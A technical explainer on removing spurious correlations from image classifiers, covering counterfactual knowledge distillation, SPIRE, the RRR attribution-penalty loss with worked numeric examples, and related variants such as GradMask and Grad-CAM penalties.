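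Setting x₂ to zero had no effect on the confounder's weight, w₂. A counterfactual search goes past zero, because the prediction has not yet changed there, and continues until the confounder indicates the wrong class. Copies like this lower w₂. Similarly, Bender and colleagues chose a threshold well beyond the decision boundary because new examples exactly on the boundary would hardly move it.

For images, the search needs a generator to keep the result realistic. Following the student's gradient directly in pixel space tends to produce an adversarial example, in which faint noise changes the prediction but a person sees no difference. The 2025 version uses SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer), which passes the gradients through a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. SCE also replaces the student with a copy that has smoother gradients, and it tries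 to change one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals for one image, it blocks changes it has already used, so each new one must alter something else.

### One photograph in the "blond hair" task

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. In the confounded version of the task, nearly all the blond people are women and nearly all the others are men, so a classifier can do well by recognising gender.

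For example, the student correctly labels a photograph of a blond woman "blond". The generator alters the face until the student predicts "not blond", producing a picture of a man whose hair is still blond. The teacher looks at the hair and judges the counterfactual false. The picture is then added to the training data, which had almost no blond men, with the label "blond". A student that still relies on gender will misclassify it, so retraining pushes the student towards using the hair.

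The generator might also have changed the hair, producing a dark-haired man. This would be a true counterfactual, but the dataset already has hundreds of dark-haired men, and adding another would strengthen the correlation. In the examples Bender and colleagues published in 2025, the counterfactuals for this task added or removed make-up before the correction and changed the hair colour after it.

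### Feedback accuracy

Retraining produces several candidate models. Choosing between them by accuracy on validation data, the labelled images set aside for this purpose, has the same weakness as relying on ordinary test accuracy, because these images usually contain the confounder too. One of Delzer and Bender's uncorrected students reached 97.5% accuracy on its validation images but 51.1% on a test set without the correlation.

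CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead:

feedback accuracy = (counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true) / (all counterfactuals generated from the validation images).

If the student relies on the relevant feature, the search has to change that feature to change the prediction, and the teacher will usually accept the result. In a 2023 experiment where a confounding brightness shift matched the label in every training image, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on unconfounded test images, while validation accuracy fell. On images of colorectal tissue, feedback accuracy and test accuracy peaked at the same point, but validation accuracy did not.

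Another option is to average the validation accuracy over groups, such as blond men and blond women. This requires group labels and enough images in each group. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of their rarest groups, and the averages greatly overestimated test performance.

However, feedback accuracy depends on the generator. If the generator always changed hair and gender together, the teacher would accept every counterfactual, even from a student that based its predictions only on gender. Feedback accuracy would then be 100%, and the training data would gain no counterexamples.

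### Teachers

A human teacher sees the original and the altered image side by side in a web interface and clicks one of two buttons. The teacher needs to know the subject but not machine learning. In the 2023 paper, the teacher could also save time by viewing similar alterations in clusters and rejecting a whole cluster at once.

Most of the experiments used an oracle teacher, a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. It discards a counterfactual if its prediction agrees with the student's and adds it otherwise. An oracle makes large experiments repeatable but has little practical use, since anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly. A third type of teacher, the counterfactual analyser, uses a map of the relevant features. It multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by 1 or −1, depending on whether the pixel belongs to a relevant feature,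 then adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total.

In 2025 Bender and colleagues compared these teachers on Squares, a set of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the confounder. The human, the oracle and the analyser all improved the student, and the oracle improved it most. A random teacher, which kept or discarded each counterfactual with equal probability, reduced the student to guessing. In Algorithm 1 every kept image carries its original label, so a random teacher adds many true counterfactuals with the wrong label. The improvement therefore came from the teachers' judgements, not just from having more images.

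### The main comparison

The main experiment used five datasets. The first two were Squares and the blond-hair task. The third was a CelebA task in which the label is "smiling" and the confounder is the opacity of a copyright tag. The fourth was Camelyon17, which consists of tissue images with and without breast cancer. Its confounder is the hospital, which is visible in the colour of the stain. The fifth was a set of 1,507 follicle images in which size and class are naturally correlated.

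For the first four, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between confounder and label. With two equally common classes, the confounder matches the label in 98% of the images and fails to match it in about 20. They measured average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy across four groups (each class with and without the confounder). A classifier that used only the confounder would be right in two groups and wrong in the other two, scoring 50%.

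Among CFKD's competitors, DiffAug adds variants from a diffusion model without any teacher. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and DFR retrains only the last layer on a balanced sample. P-ClArC removes a direction associated with the confounder from the network's internal activations, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to such a direction.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
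|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | **94.5** |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** |

CFKD came first on four datasets. The paper describes its lead on all four as wide, but while it was wide on Squares and Smiling, it was only 1.6 points over DFR on the blond-hair task. On Camelyon17, RR-ClArC came first with 81.3%, compared with 78.7% for CFKD.

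On Camelyon17, the gap is larger for each method's worst group, where Delzer and Bender report accuracies of 68.7% for RR-ClArC and 45.9% for CFKD. In a second version of the dataset, with the confounder unbalanced in only one class, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated tissue images looked plausible to them, but they had no ground truth for what a good counterfactual should look like.

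Their study covered nine datasets or versions of datasets, and CFKD had the highest average on six. The study is not an independent test, because both authors helped develop CFKD and its scores for the five datasets in the table are identical to those of 2025. Some of the other scores changed. DFR rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles, which reduced CFKD's lead there to 1.2 points.

It is also debatable which side the comparison favours. Bender and colleagues point out that the other correction methods, except DiffAug, received perfect group labels, while CFKD received none. But CFKD used an oracle trained for the task on unconfounded data, and in the 2026 study this oracle evaluated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image. CFKD also improved the student when the confounder and the label were uncorrelated. Bender and colleagues attribute this to other, unknown confounders,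 but the oracle's feedback may also have transferred some information from its additional data.

### No minority examples, and a foundation model

In the most extreme test, the correlation was 1.0, so the training data contained no image that broke the pattern. Labels alone cannot separate the relevant feature from the confounder in such data, as in the two-feature model with x₁ = x₂. DFR and RR-ClArC were not applicable. CFKD still worked, with little loss of accuracy on Squares and somewhat more on Smiling. The 2023 experiments had produced a similar result with a copyright tag, a brightness shift and a colour shift as confounders. These confounders are all visually simple. Generating a convincing blond man after training on blond women but no blond men is harder, and neither paper tested this at a correlation of 1.0.

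Bender and colleagues also corrected classifiers based on UNI, a foundation model for pathology (a large network trained on a broad range of images for use in many tasks). On Camelyon17, CFKD raised the accuracy of a classifier that used UNI's fixed features from 70.6% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for DFR. When they trained UNI itself further on the task, CFKD raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.6%. Pre-training had therefore reduced the problem but not removed it. Both corrected versions were still less accurate than the corrected small network, which had started from random weights and reached 78.7%.

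### How much depends on the generator

In another experiment, Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three earlier methods for generating counterfactuals and left the rest of CFKD unchanged.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

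ACE nearly matched SCE on Smiling but brought no gain on the other two. It keeps pixel changes small, which suits a tag in one corner but not a background or a stain that covers the whole picture. DiME and FastDiME left the Camelyon17 classifier worse than before. Bender and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a preference for small features, searches that fail to converge and a lack of variety. Some generators also change the relevant feature and the confounder together, which moves an example from one large group to the other and adds nothing to the small groups.

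SCE is slow. CFKD required the most computation of any method in Delzer and Bender's study, so they could not search thoroughly for better settings when it failed on Camelyon17. More than two classes would require even more computation, because each counterfactual covers only one change of class.

### SPIRE: adding and removing whole objects

A simpler approach is available when the confounder is a separate object. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method for classifiers that use one object to detect another. The main example is a tennis-racket detector trained on COCO, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. The detector found 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people, but only 41.2% in pictures without them. When SPIRE removed the people from photographs that showed both people and rackets, the prediction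 changed 63% of the time.

SPIRE then adds altered photographs to the training set until people are equally common with and without rackets. Suppose that of 200 training photographs, 90 show both a person and a racket, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person and 90 neither. SPIRE makes 40 racket-only photographs by removing people from the first group and 40 by adding rackets to the last. It also makes 40 person-only photographs by removing rackets from the first group and 40 by adding people to the last, so all four groups have 90 photographs.

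Removing only the people would have introduced a new confounder. A removed object leaves a grey box behind, and if every grey box appeared next to a racket, the classifier could learn that boxes indicate rackets. SPIRE therefore also removes rackets from some photographs, so that grey boxes are equally common with both labels. SPIRE cannot achieve this balance when the two objects rarely appear together. It then has to add objects to pictures with the label and remove them from pictures without it, so the traces of editing correlate with the label.

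In 2021 experiments on pairs of objects from COCO, SPIRE corrected strong correlations better than five earlier methods, including the RRR loss. On the full dataset, it found 29 suspicious pairs. Correcting them raised average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced data and lowered it from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. The gain on balanced data was much larger, from 48.9 to 83.2, for a classifier that relied partly on the presence of aeroplanes to tell runways from streets.

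SPIRE doesn't require anyone to judge individual images, because the changed object is already known. But it needs object outlines or some substitute for them, someone still has to decide which pairs are spurious, and it cannot resize a follicle. The later CFKD papers do not compare CFKD with SPIRE, so no direct measurement shows how the two differ on the same task.

For photographs without outlines, Plumb and colleagues tried editing the network's internal representation of the image instead of its pixels. The effect on the racket detector was small, but generators published in 2026 build on a similar idea.

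### Faster generators in 2026

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replace SCE's step-by-step search with a single calculation. A fixed foundation model turns the image into a vector z, and a dictionary supplies directions v in the space of these vectors, each ideally corresponding to one visible property. A linear approximation of the student, with weights w, gives its score as w·z. To reverse the score by moving only along v, the method adds

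δ = −(2 w·z / w·v) v,

since w·(z + δ) = −w·z. A diffusion model then turns the new vector back into an image.

On Squares, this method, DiDAE, produced about 64 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. At those rates, generating four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images would take about a minute with DiDAE and roughly two days with SCE. DiDAE's correction was slightly weaker, closing 82.6% of the gap between the student's accuracy and 100% on Squares, compared with 88.8% for SCE. On the blond-hair task, DiDAE closed 20.4% of the gap and SCE closed 23.4%.

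The diffusion model in DiDAE is conditional, meaning it draws an image to match a given input, here the vector. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) warns that such generators learn the correlations between inputs and images in their training data, including spurious ones. A generator trained on the student's confounded data could therefore change the confounder whenever it changes the relevant feature, and neither the teacher nor feedback accuracy would detect this failure.

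In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) extend DiDAE so that the teacher makes one decision per direction instead of one per image. They applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions and a generator already trained on natural images. The program ranked the directions by how often moving along them changed the classifier's prediction. The highest-ranked directions included graffiti, a confounder known from earlier work, and a view down a receding railway track, which was new. One round of CFKD on the track direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

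## How does a loss penalise attributions inside a mask?

The best-known attribution penalty is the RRR loss of Ross and colleagues, which penalises the input gradient inside the user's mask. It doesn't require a method for filling the marked region or a generator that can redraw it. But the model must be differentiable, which excludes the decision trees and random forests that counterexamples can correct.

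### The three terms

The RRR loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and j over the input values, such as the pixels of an image.

The first term is the cross-entropy. The model assigns example n the probability ŷₙₖ of belonging to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

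The second term is the attribution penalty. Aₙⱼ comes from the mask and equals 1 if the user marked input value j as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log probabilities changes when xₙⱼ changes slightly. Multiplying by Aₙⱼ removes the derivatives for unmarked values, and squaring makes positive and negative derivatives count equally. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy.

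The third term is an ordinary penalty on large values of the model's weights, θᵢ, and has nothing to do with explanations. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001.

An example without a mask has only zeros in its row of A and adds nothing to the penalty, so the user can annotate just part of the dataset. Each example has its own row, so the user can mark a pixel as irrelevant in one image but not in another. A mask of all ones discourages sensitivity to the whole input. If the penalty also uses one class's log probability instead of the sum, the result is double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun proposed in 1992 to improve generalisation. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) used that version to make classifiers harder to fool with slightly altered images.

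### Why the loss does not enlarge relevant gradients

A loss could also reward large gradients on the relevant part of the input. Ross and colleagues decided against this because in many models these gradients should be small far from the boundary between classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

The two-feature model illustrates the first reason. With the ideal weights (3, 0), the gradient of the probability with respect to the relevant feature is 0.136 at the input (1, 1), but only 0.0004 at (3, 3), where the evidence for class 1 is stronger. The model is right for the right reasons at both inputs, yet a term that rewarded large gradients would penalise it for being confident at (3, 3). Penalising the gradient of an irrelevant feature avoids this problem, because the correct gradient is zero at every input.

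The loss needs no separate term for the relevant features, because minimising the cross-entropy already pushes the model to use them. If using the confounder incurs a large penalty, the model can keep its cross-entropy low only by fitting the labels in some other way.

### The penalty with two classes

With two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the sum inside the penalty is log p + log(1 − p). The derivative of log p with respect to the logit z is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. Adding them and applying the chain rule gives

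∂/∂xⱼ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂xⱼ.

The penalty therefore multiplies the logit's gradient by a factor that depends only on the prediction's confidence, then squares the product. The factor approaches 1 in size as p approaches 0 or 1, so confident predictions receive the largest penalty for a given gradient. It is zero at p = 0.5, so an undecided prediction receives no penalty, however strongly its logit depends on the masked feature.

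In slides for a 2017 conference talk, Ross and colleagues give an interpretation that explains the zero. Apart from its sign, the sum of the log probabilities is the number of classes times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction, which they describe as a distance from total uncertainty. The penalty therefore limits how far a small change in a masked pixel can move the prediction towards or away from a uniform guess. The distance is smallest at a uniform guess, so its derivative there is zero.

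For K classes with logits zₖ and probabilities pₖ, the same calculation gives Σₖ (1 − Kpₖ) ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ. When a network gives one digit out of ten a probability near 1, this is close to the negative of the sum of the derivatives of the nine gaps between the winning logit and the others. If a pixel widens some gaps and narrows others, the derivatives partly cancel before the squaring, and the penalty underestimates the pixel's influence.

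### The two-feature model with x₂ masked

If the user masks x₂ in the earlier example, with weights (1, 2), input (1, 1) and label 1, the predicted probability p is 0.953, so 1 − 2p is −0.905. Multiplying this by the logit's gradient with respect to x₂, which is 2, gives −1.81. The penalty is the square of that, 3.28, while the prediction loss is only 0.049.

The penalty is 0 for the weights (3, 0), 3.28 for (1, 2) and 7.37 for (0, 3), so it distinguishes the three pairs, which the label could not do.

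The prediction loss and the weighted penalty are equal when λ = 0.049/3.28, or about 0.015. With that value, and leaving out the small weight term, the derivatives are:

| Term | Derivative for w₁ | Derivative for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| 0.015 × penalty | +0.010 | +0.059 |
| Sum | −0.038 | +0.012 |

One gradient step of size 1 moves the weights from (1, 2) to about (1.04, 1.99). This raises the relevant weight and lowers the confounder's, whereas the prediction loss alone would raise both.

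The penalty's derivative for w₁ is also positive, although the user masked only x₂. Lowering w₁ makes the prediction less certain, which moves the factor 1 − 2p closer to zero, so training can reduce the penalty by making the model less confident as well as by removing its reliance on the confounder. A gradient step from the weights (1, 2) lowers w₂ without lowering w₁ only if λ is between about 0.012 and 0.073. Below that range, the step would still raise w₂, and above it, the step would lower both weights.

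Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give a more general result for linear models trained with a penalty on the squared gradient of the score in an unwanted direction. If some weights both minimise the prediction loss and ignore that direction, training with the penalty selects exactly such weights, for any positive λ. In the two-feature model with x₁ = x₂, the selected weights would have w₂ = 0.

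The RRR loss does not quite meet the conditions of this proof. Cross-entropy has no minimum when a model can separate the classes perfectly, because larger weights always reduce it further. The third term also pushes the two features' weights towards being equal, but only slightly. If w₁ and w₂ add up to 3, λ is 0.015 and λ₂ is 0.0001, the loss for the input (1, 1) is lowest when the confounder contributes about 0.8% of the logit.

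### Why the sum over classes matters

Ross and colleagues also tried penalising the log probability of the predicted class alone. With two classes, and p as the probability of the predicted one, the factor is then 1 − p instead of 1 − 2p. The two penalties respond to confidence in opposite ways, as the values for a logit gradient of 2 show:

| Probability of the predicted class | Penalty, sum over classes | Penalty, predicted class only |
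|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.953 | 3.28 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.000004 |

For the input (1, 1), the penalty on the predicted class alone is 0.009, and λ would have to be about 5.4 for λ times the penalty to equal the prediction loss. A larger λ would not help, because the penalty's derivative with respect to w₂ is −0.008, so gradient descent on the penalty would raise the confounder's weight. The derivative is negative because 1 − p shrinks faster than w₂ grows.

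In a related criticism, Fel and colleagues show that for a linear model with a squared-error loss, a penalty on the gradient of the loss vanishes whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if the model relies only on the unwanted feature. They attribute this penalty to the 2017 paper, but the formula in that paper sums over the classes and does not vanish when the model fits the data confidently.

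In practice, the choice made less difference than the example suggests. Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable, with slightly more stable results for the sum. They suggest that using the predicted class may cause problems near the decision boundary, where that class changes abruptly. The penalty also applies from the start of training, when the network's predictions are not yet confident and the predicted-class version still has some effect.

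### How training differentiates through a gradient

The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, and gradient descent needs the derivative of that penalty with respect to the weights. Software computes it in four steps:

1. A forward pass computes the probabilities from the input.
2. A first backward pass computes the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to the input. The software records this calculation instead of discarding it.
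3. The program applies the mask, squares the remaining values, adds them up and adds the weighted result to the prediction loss.
4. A second backward pass computes the derivative of the total with respect to every weight. It goes back through the recorded gradient calculation as well as the original forward pass.

This takes a few lines of code in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. Fel and colleagues note that it never requires the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be enormous for a large network.

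Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the forward pass and the first backward pass as one network of twice the depth, then runs ordinary backpropagation through it. For a network with L layers, Etmann counts 5L − 2 linear operations with a penalty of this type and 2L − 1 without it. These operations, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, take up most of the computing time. The network Ross and colleagues used has three layers of weights, so the count rises from 5 to 13.

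Their network also used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and one might expect the penalty to provide no gradient for training. A network with a single hidden unit shows that it does. Let

z = v · max(0, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂).

When the unit is active, the derivative of z with respect to x₂ is vu₂, which depends on the weights and stays constant under small changes in the input. The squared gradient (vu₂)² has the derivative 2v²u₂ with respect to u₂ and 2vu₂² with respect to v, so gradient descent on it shrinks both weights. The relevant feature x₁ also passes through v, so the penalty on the confounder weakens the effect of x₁ on z too, unless the cross-entropy term compensates by raising u₁ or another unit carries x₁ instead.

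When the unit is inactive, its input gradient is zero, so the penalty jumps as the unit switches on or off. These jumps could make training unstable, but Etmann found in a small example that averaging over a batch of inputs smooths them out, and concluded that they are a minor problem in practice.

### Choosing λ

If the validation images contain the confounder, validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ, just as it is for choosing among CFKD's candidate models. The penalty discourages the model from using a feature that helps classify those images. On Decoy MNIST, where the patches made the training images easier to classify, accuracy on a validation set with matching patches would probably be highest at λ = 0.

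Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the weighted penalty is roughly as large as the cross-entropy. In their test, where they compared the two terms at their initial values, test accuracy was also highest in this range, and a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference.

If λ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than random guessing. A network that gives every input the same probabilities has an input gradient of zero, so its penalty is also zero. With ten equally likely classes, its cross-entropy is 2.30 per example, which is poor but very small compared with a nonzero penalty multiplied by a huge λ.

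Ross and colleagues used λ = 1000 for most of their experiments, compared with 0.015 in the two-feature model. Much of the gap could come from the scale of the inputs. The patch shades in Decoy MNIST imply pixel values from 0 to 255. If x₂ in the two-feature model ran up to 255 instead of 1, its weight would have to be 2/255 for the model to make the same predictions. The squared gradient would then be about 65,000 (255²) times smaller, and the two terms would be equal at a λ of about 960. The closeness to 1000 is a coincidence, since the real network had ten classes and sixteen masked pixels per image.

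The λ that makes the two terms equal also depends on the stage of training. If the weights are still (0.1, 0.2), on the original scale, then p is 0.574, the prediction loss is 0.554 and the penalty is only 0.0009, so λ would have to be about 625. A value of λ therefore means little without the scale of the inputs and the stage of training at which the terms were compared.

### The experiments of 2017

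When Ross and colleagues masked the patch in every training image of Decoy MNIST, test accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, the same network's accuracy on plain MNIST. The patches in the test images are randomly shaded, so this gain, like the one from the counterexamples of 2019, means that the correction changed the network's behaviour and not only its explanations.

Later work confirmed the improvement but found it incomplete. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) divided the Decoy MNIST test images into groups and measured the average accuracy across groups and the accuracy of the worst group. It compared the RRR loss with its own variant, which also limits how much the gradient can change when the masked pixels change.

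| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| RRR loss | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Robust variant | 97.0% | 94.7% |

Ghitu and colleagues argue that the RRR loss works well only with a strong penalty on the weights. That penalty makes the network smoother, so a small gradient at one point is better evidence of how the network behaves at nearby points, but it also makes the relevant features harder to learn. Their results on ISIC, a skin-lesion image dataset with noisy and incomplete masks, fit this argument. The RRR loss raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. By their measure, the network had become insensitive to the relevant features as well as the masked ones.

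Iris-Cancer, the second dataset in the 2017 paper, tests the loss on tabular data. Ross and colleagues took 50 examples from each of the two classes in a breast cancer dataset and joined each example to the measurements of an iris flower, using a different species for each class. The resulting dataset has 100 examples with 34 features, four of which describe the flower and act as the confounder.

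The uncorrected network had an average test accuracy of 92% over 350 random splits into training and test data. Removing the four iris features from the test examples lowered its accuracy to 81%. When a mask covered these features during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test examples included them. Deleting the four columns would also have solved this problem, because they are irrelevant in every example, but the experiment shows that the penalty can achieve nearly the same effect while leaving them in place.

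On the third dataset, the tiny colour images, the network always learned the corner rule by default. When Ross and colleagues masked the corners in some of the training images, the network switched to the top-row rule. The switch was gradual, and the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of λ values and numbers of masks.

The switch required about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. Batch size helps explain this. With 50 masked images among roughly 20,000, a random batch of 256 contains fewer than one on average, and about half of all batches contain none. Little or nothing therefore counteracts the cross-entropy in most batches.

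The evidence for the switch is less direct than on Decoy MNIST. Both rules fit every label, so accuracy cannot show which one a network has learned. Ross and colleagues instead recorded where the largest input gradients fell in 1,000 test images, which is close to the quantity that the penalty suppresses. However, a network must use at least one of the two rules to be accurate on this task.

When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network also needed less data, reaching 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough for the network to learn the harder top-row rule.

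### Find another explanation

A user who does not know which features are irrelevant cannot draw a mask. For this case, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called "find another explanation", which makes masks from the gradients of earlier models:

1. Train a first model without any mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set. Mark every component that is at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one.
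3. Train a second model from the beginning with these marks as the mask, so that it has to rely on something else.
4. Add the second model's large components to the mask, train a third model, and continue in the same way.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

The threshold of 0.67 usually marked between 2% and 5% of the components. An expert then looks at the models and picks the one with the best reasons. Ross and colleagues also suggest labelling examples on which the models disagree, and using the number of accurate models as a rough measure of how redundant the data is.

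On the colour images, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected when no other rule exists. Its low accuracy is hard to interpret because Ross and colleagues had raised λ to a million for that model, and a penalty that large could have prevented learning even if another rule had existed.

On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models had lower training accuracy, smaller gradients on those measurements and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of plain MNIST, although nobody had identified the patches beforehand.

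The procedure was less successful in other cases. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from one model to the next and mostly remained plausible, but test accuracy was unstable. On Decoy MNIST, the last models began to use the patches again in some images. Results were erratic when λ made the penalty a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy.

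Ross describes a more basic failure in the 2018 thesis. When both features are positive in one class and negative in the other, either feature alone separates the classes, so the procedure should find one model per feature. But the first network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. The gradients for both features are then large everywhere, so the mask covers the whole input, and the penalty on the second model is uniform and does not direct it to either feature.

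The same thing can happen in the two-feature model. With the weights (1, 2), the gradient for x₁ is half as large as that for x₂. This ratio is below the threshold of 0.67, so the mask covers only x₂ and the next model learns to use x₁. With the weights (1.5, 1.5), the mask covers both features. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, a model that starts with both weights near zero ends up close to (1.5, 1.5). The 2017 paper treated falling accuracy or unchanging explanations as a sign that the procedure had covered the space of possible models. In the thesis, Ross says only that the procedure may have done so.

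Ross's solution is to train the models at the same time and penalise similarity between their input gradients. If g and h are the gradients of two models for the same input, the penalty is

(g·h)² / ((g·g)(h·h) + 0.000001),

the squared cosine of the angle between them, with a small constant to avoid division by zero. It is close to 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. Two models with the weights (1.5, 1.5) have a penalty of almost exactly 1, while models with the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a penalty of 0. In Ross's example, a linear model can separate the classes perfectly only if neither weight is negative, so the only two such models at right angles are those that use one feature each. The jointly trained networks did learn one vertical and one horizontal boundary.

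*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) develops the idea further under the name local independence training. One test uses an artificial dataset with eight features, in which four functions give the same label as each other on every training example. Ordinary training produced a dense combination of almost all four functions, even with logistic regression and decision trees. Local independence training recovered the separate functions.

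## What changes when the penalty uses another explanation method?

The RRR loss penalises input gradients, but the same construction works with other attributions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, give the general form:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ L_exp(expl(x), t),

where f(x) is the prediction, expl(x) is the model's explanation of it and t is the explanation the user wants. In the RRR loss, expl(x) is the input gradient and t is zero inside the mask. Another explanation can take its place if software can differentiate it with respect to the model's weights. The choice determines what counts as using the marked region, which models the loss fits and how long training takes.

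### GradMask: the difference between two classes

The smallest change is to keep the input gradient but compute it for a different output. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, worked with medical scans in which an outline marks the tumour or organ, so their mask M covers everything outside the outline. Their basic loss adds the length of the masked gradient of z₁, the logit for the unhealthy class. A second version uses the contrast between the two classes:

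L_exp = ‖M · ∂|z₁ − z₀|/∂x‖.

Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit raises both logits by 5. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so the prediction stays the same. The basic penalty for this pixel is 5 and the contrast penalty is 0. Now suppose that brightening another pixel by one unit leaves z₁ unchanged and lowers z₀ by 2. The prediction shifts towards "unhealthy", but the basic penalty is 0, while the contrast penalty is 2.

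The logit of the two-feature model is already such a difference, so the contrast penalty for x₂ is |w₂|, or 2 for the weights (1, 2). Unlike the RRR loss, this penalty does not depend on the model's confidence, so training cannot reduce it by lowering w₁.

In 2019 Simpson and colleagues tested the contrast version on four tasks with only 64 or 128 training images each. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Over 20 runs, the average AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for livers, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for hearts, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. The variation between runs was about as large as these changes. No task had a known confounder, so the experiment tests whether the penalty reduces overfitting in general, not whether it removes a particular wrong reason.

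### RRR-G: Grad-CAM in place of pixel gradients

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer:

L_exp = Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂hₙⱼ Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)².

Here h stands for the values in that layer, and cₖ is a weight that compensates for classes of unequal size. Otherwise this is the RRR penalty. They describe it as corresponding to Grad-CAM, but a Grad-CAM map also multiplies the averaged gradients by the feature maps. Friedrich and colleagues, who call the method RRR-G, penalise the finished map instead:

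L_exp = Σₙ (Mₙ · norm(GradCAM(xₙ)))².

The two formulas can disagree because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so the first formula penalises a marked region that counts against the class, but the second does not. If the normalisation rescales each map so that its largest value is 1, the network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the whole map and has to move attribution out of the mask.

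Both versions need a convolutional network and a mask at the coarse resolution of its last feature maps, but they train fairly quickly. Friedrich and colleagues measured 291 seconds for a training run on Decoy MNIST with RRR-G, 492 seconds with the RRR loss and 96 seconds without correction.

### The sugar-beet study

Schramowski and colleagues developed their loss for a problem in plant research. Biologists cut discs two centimetres wide from sugar-beet leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. Some leaves came from healthy plants and others from plants sprayed with spores of *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot disease. The task was to tell the two groups apart, but only about half of the samples from sprayed plants had visible spots.

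A hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of wavelengths, photographed each disc on five consecutive days. It covered the visible range and part of the infrared, from 380 to 1,010 nanometres. The dataset has 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of inoculated ones. All images of one disc went into the same part of the data, so a network could not score well in testing by recognising individual leaves.

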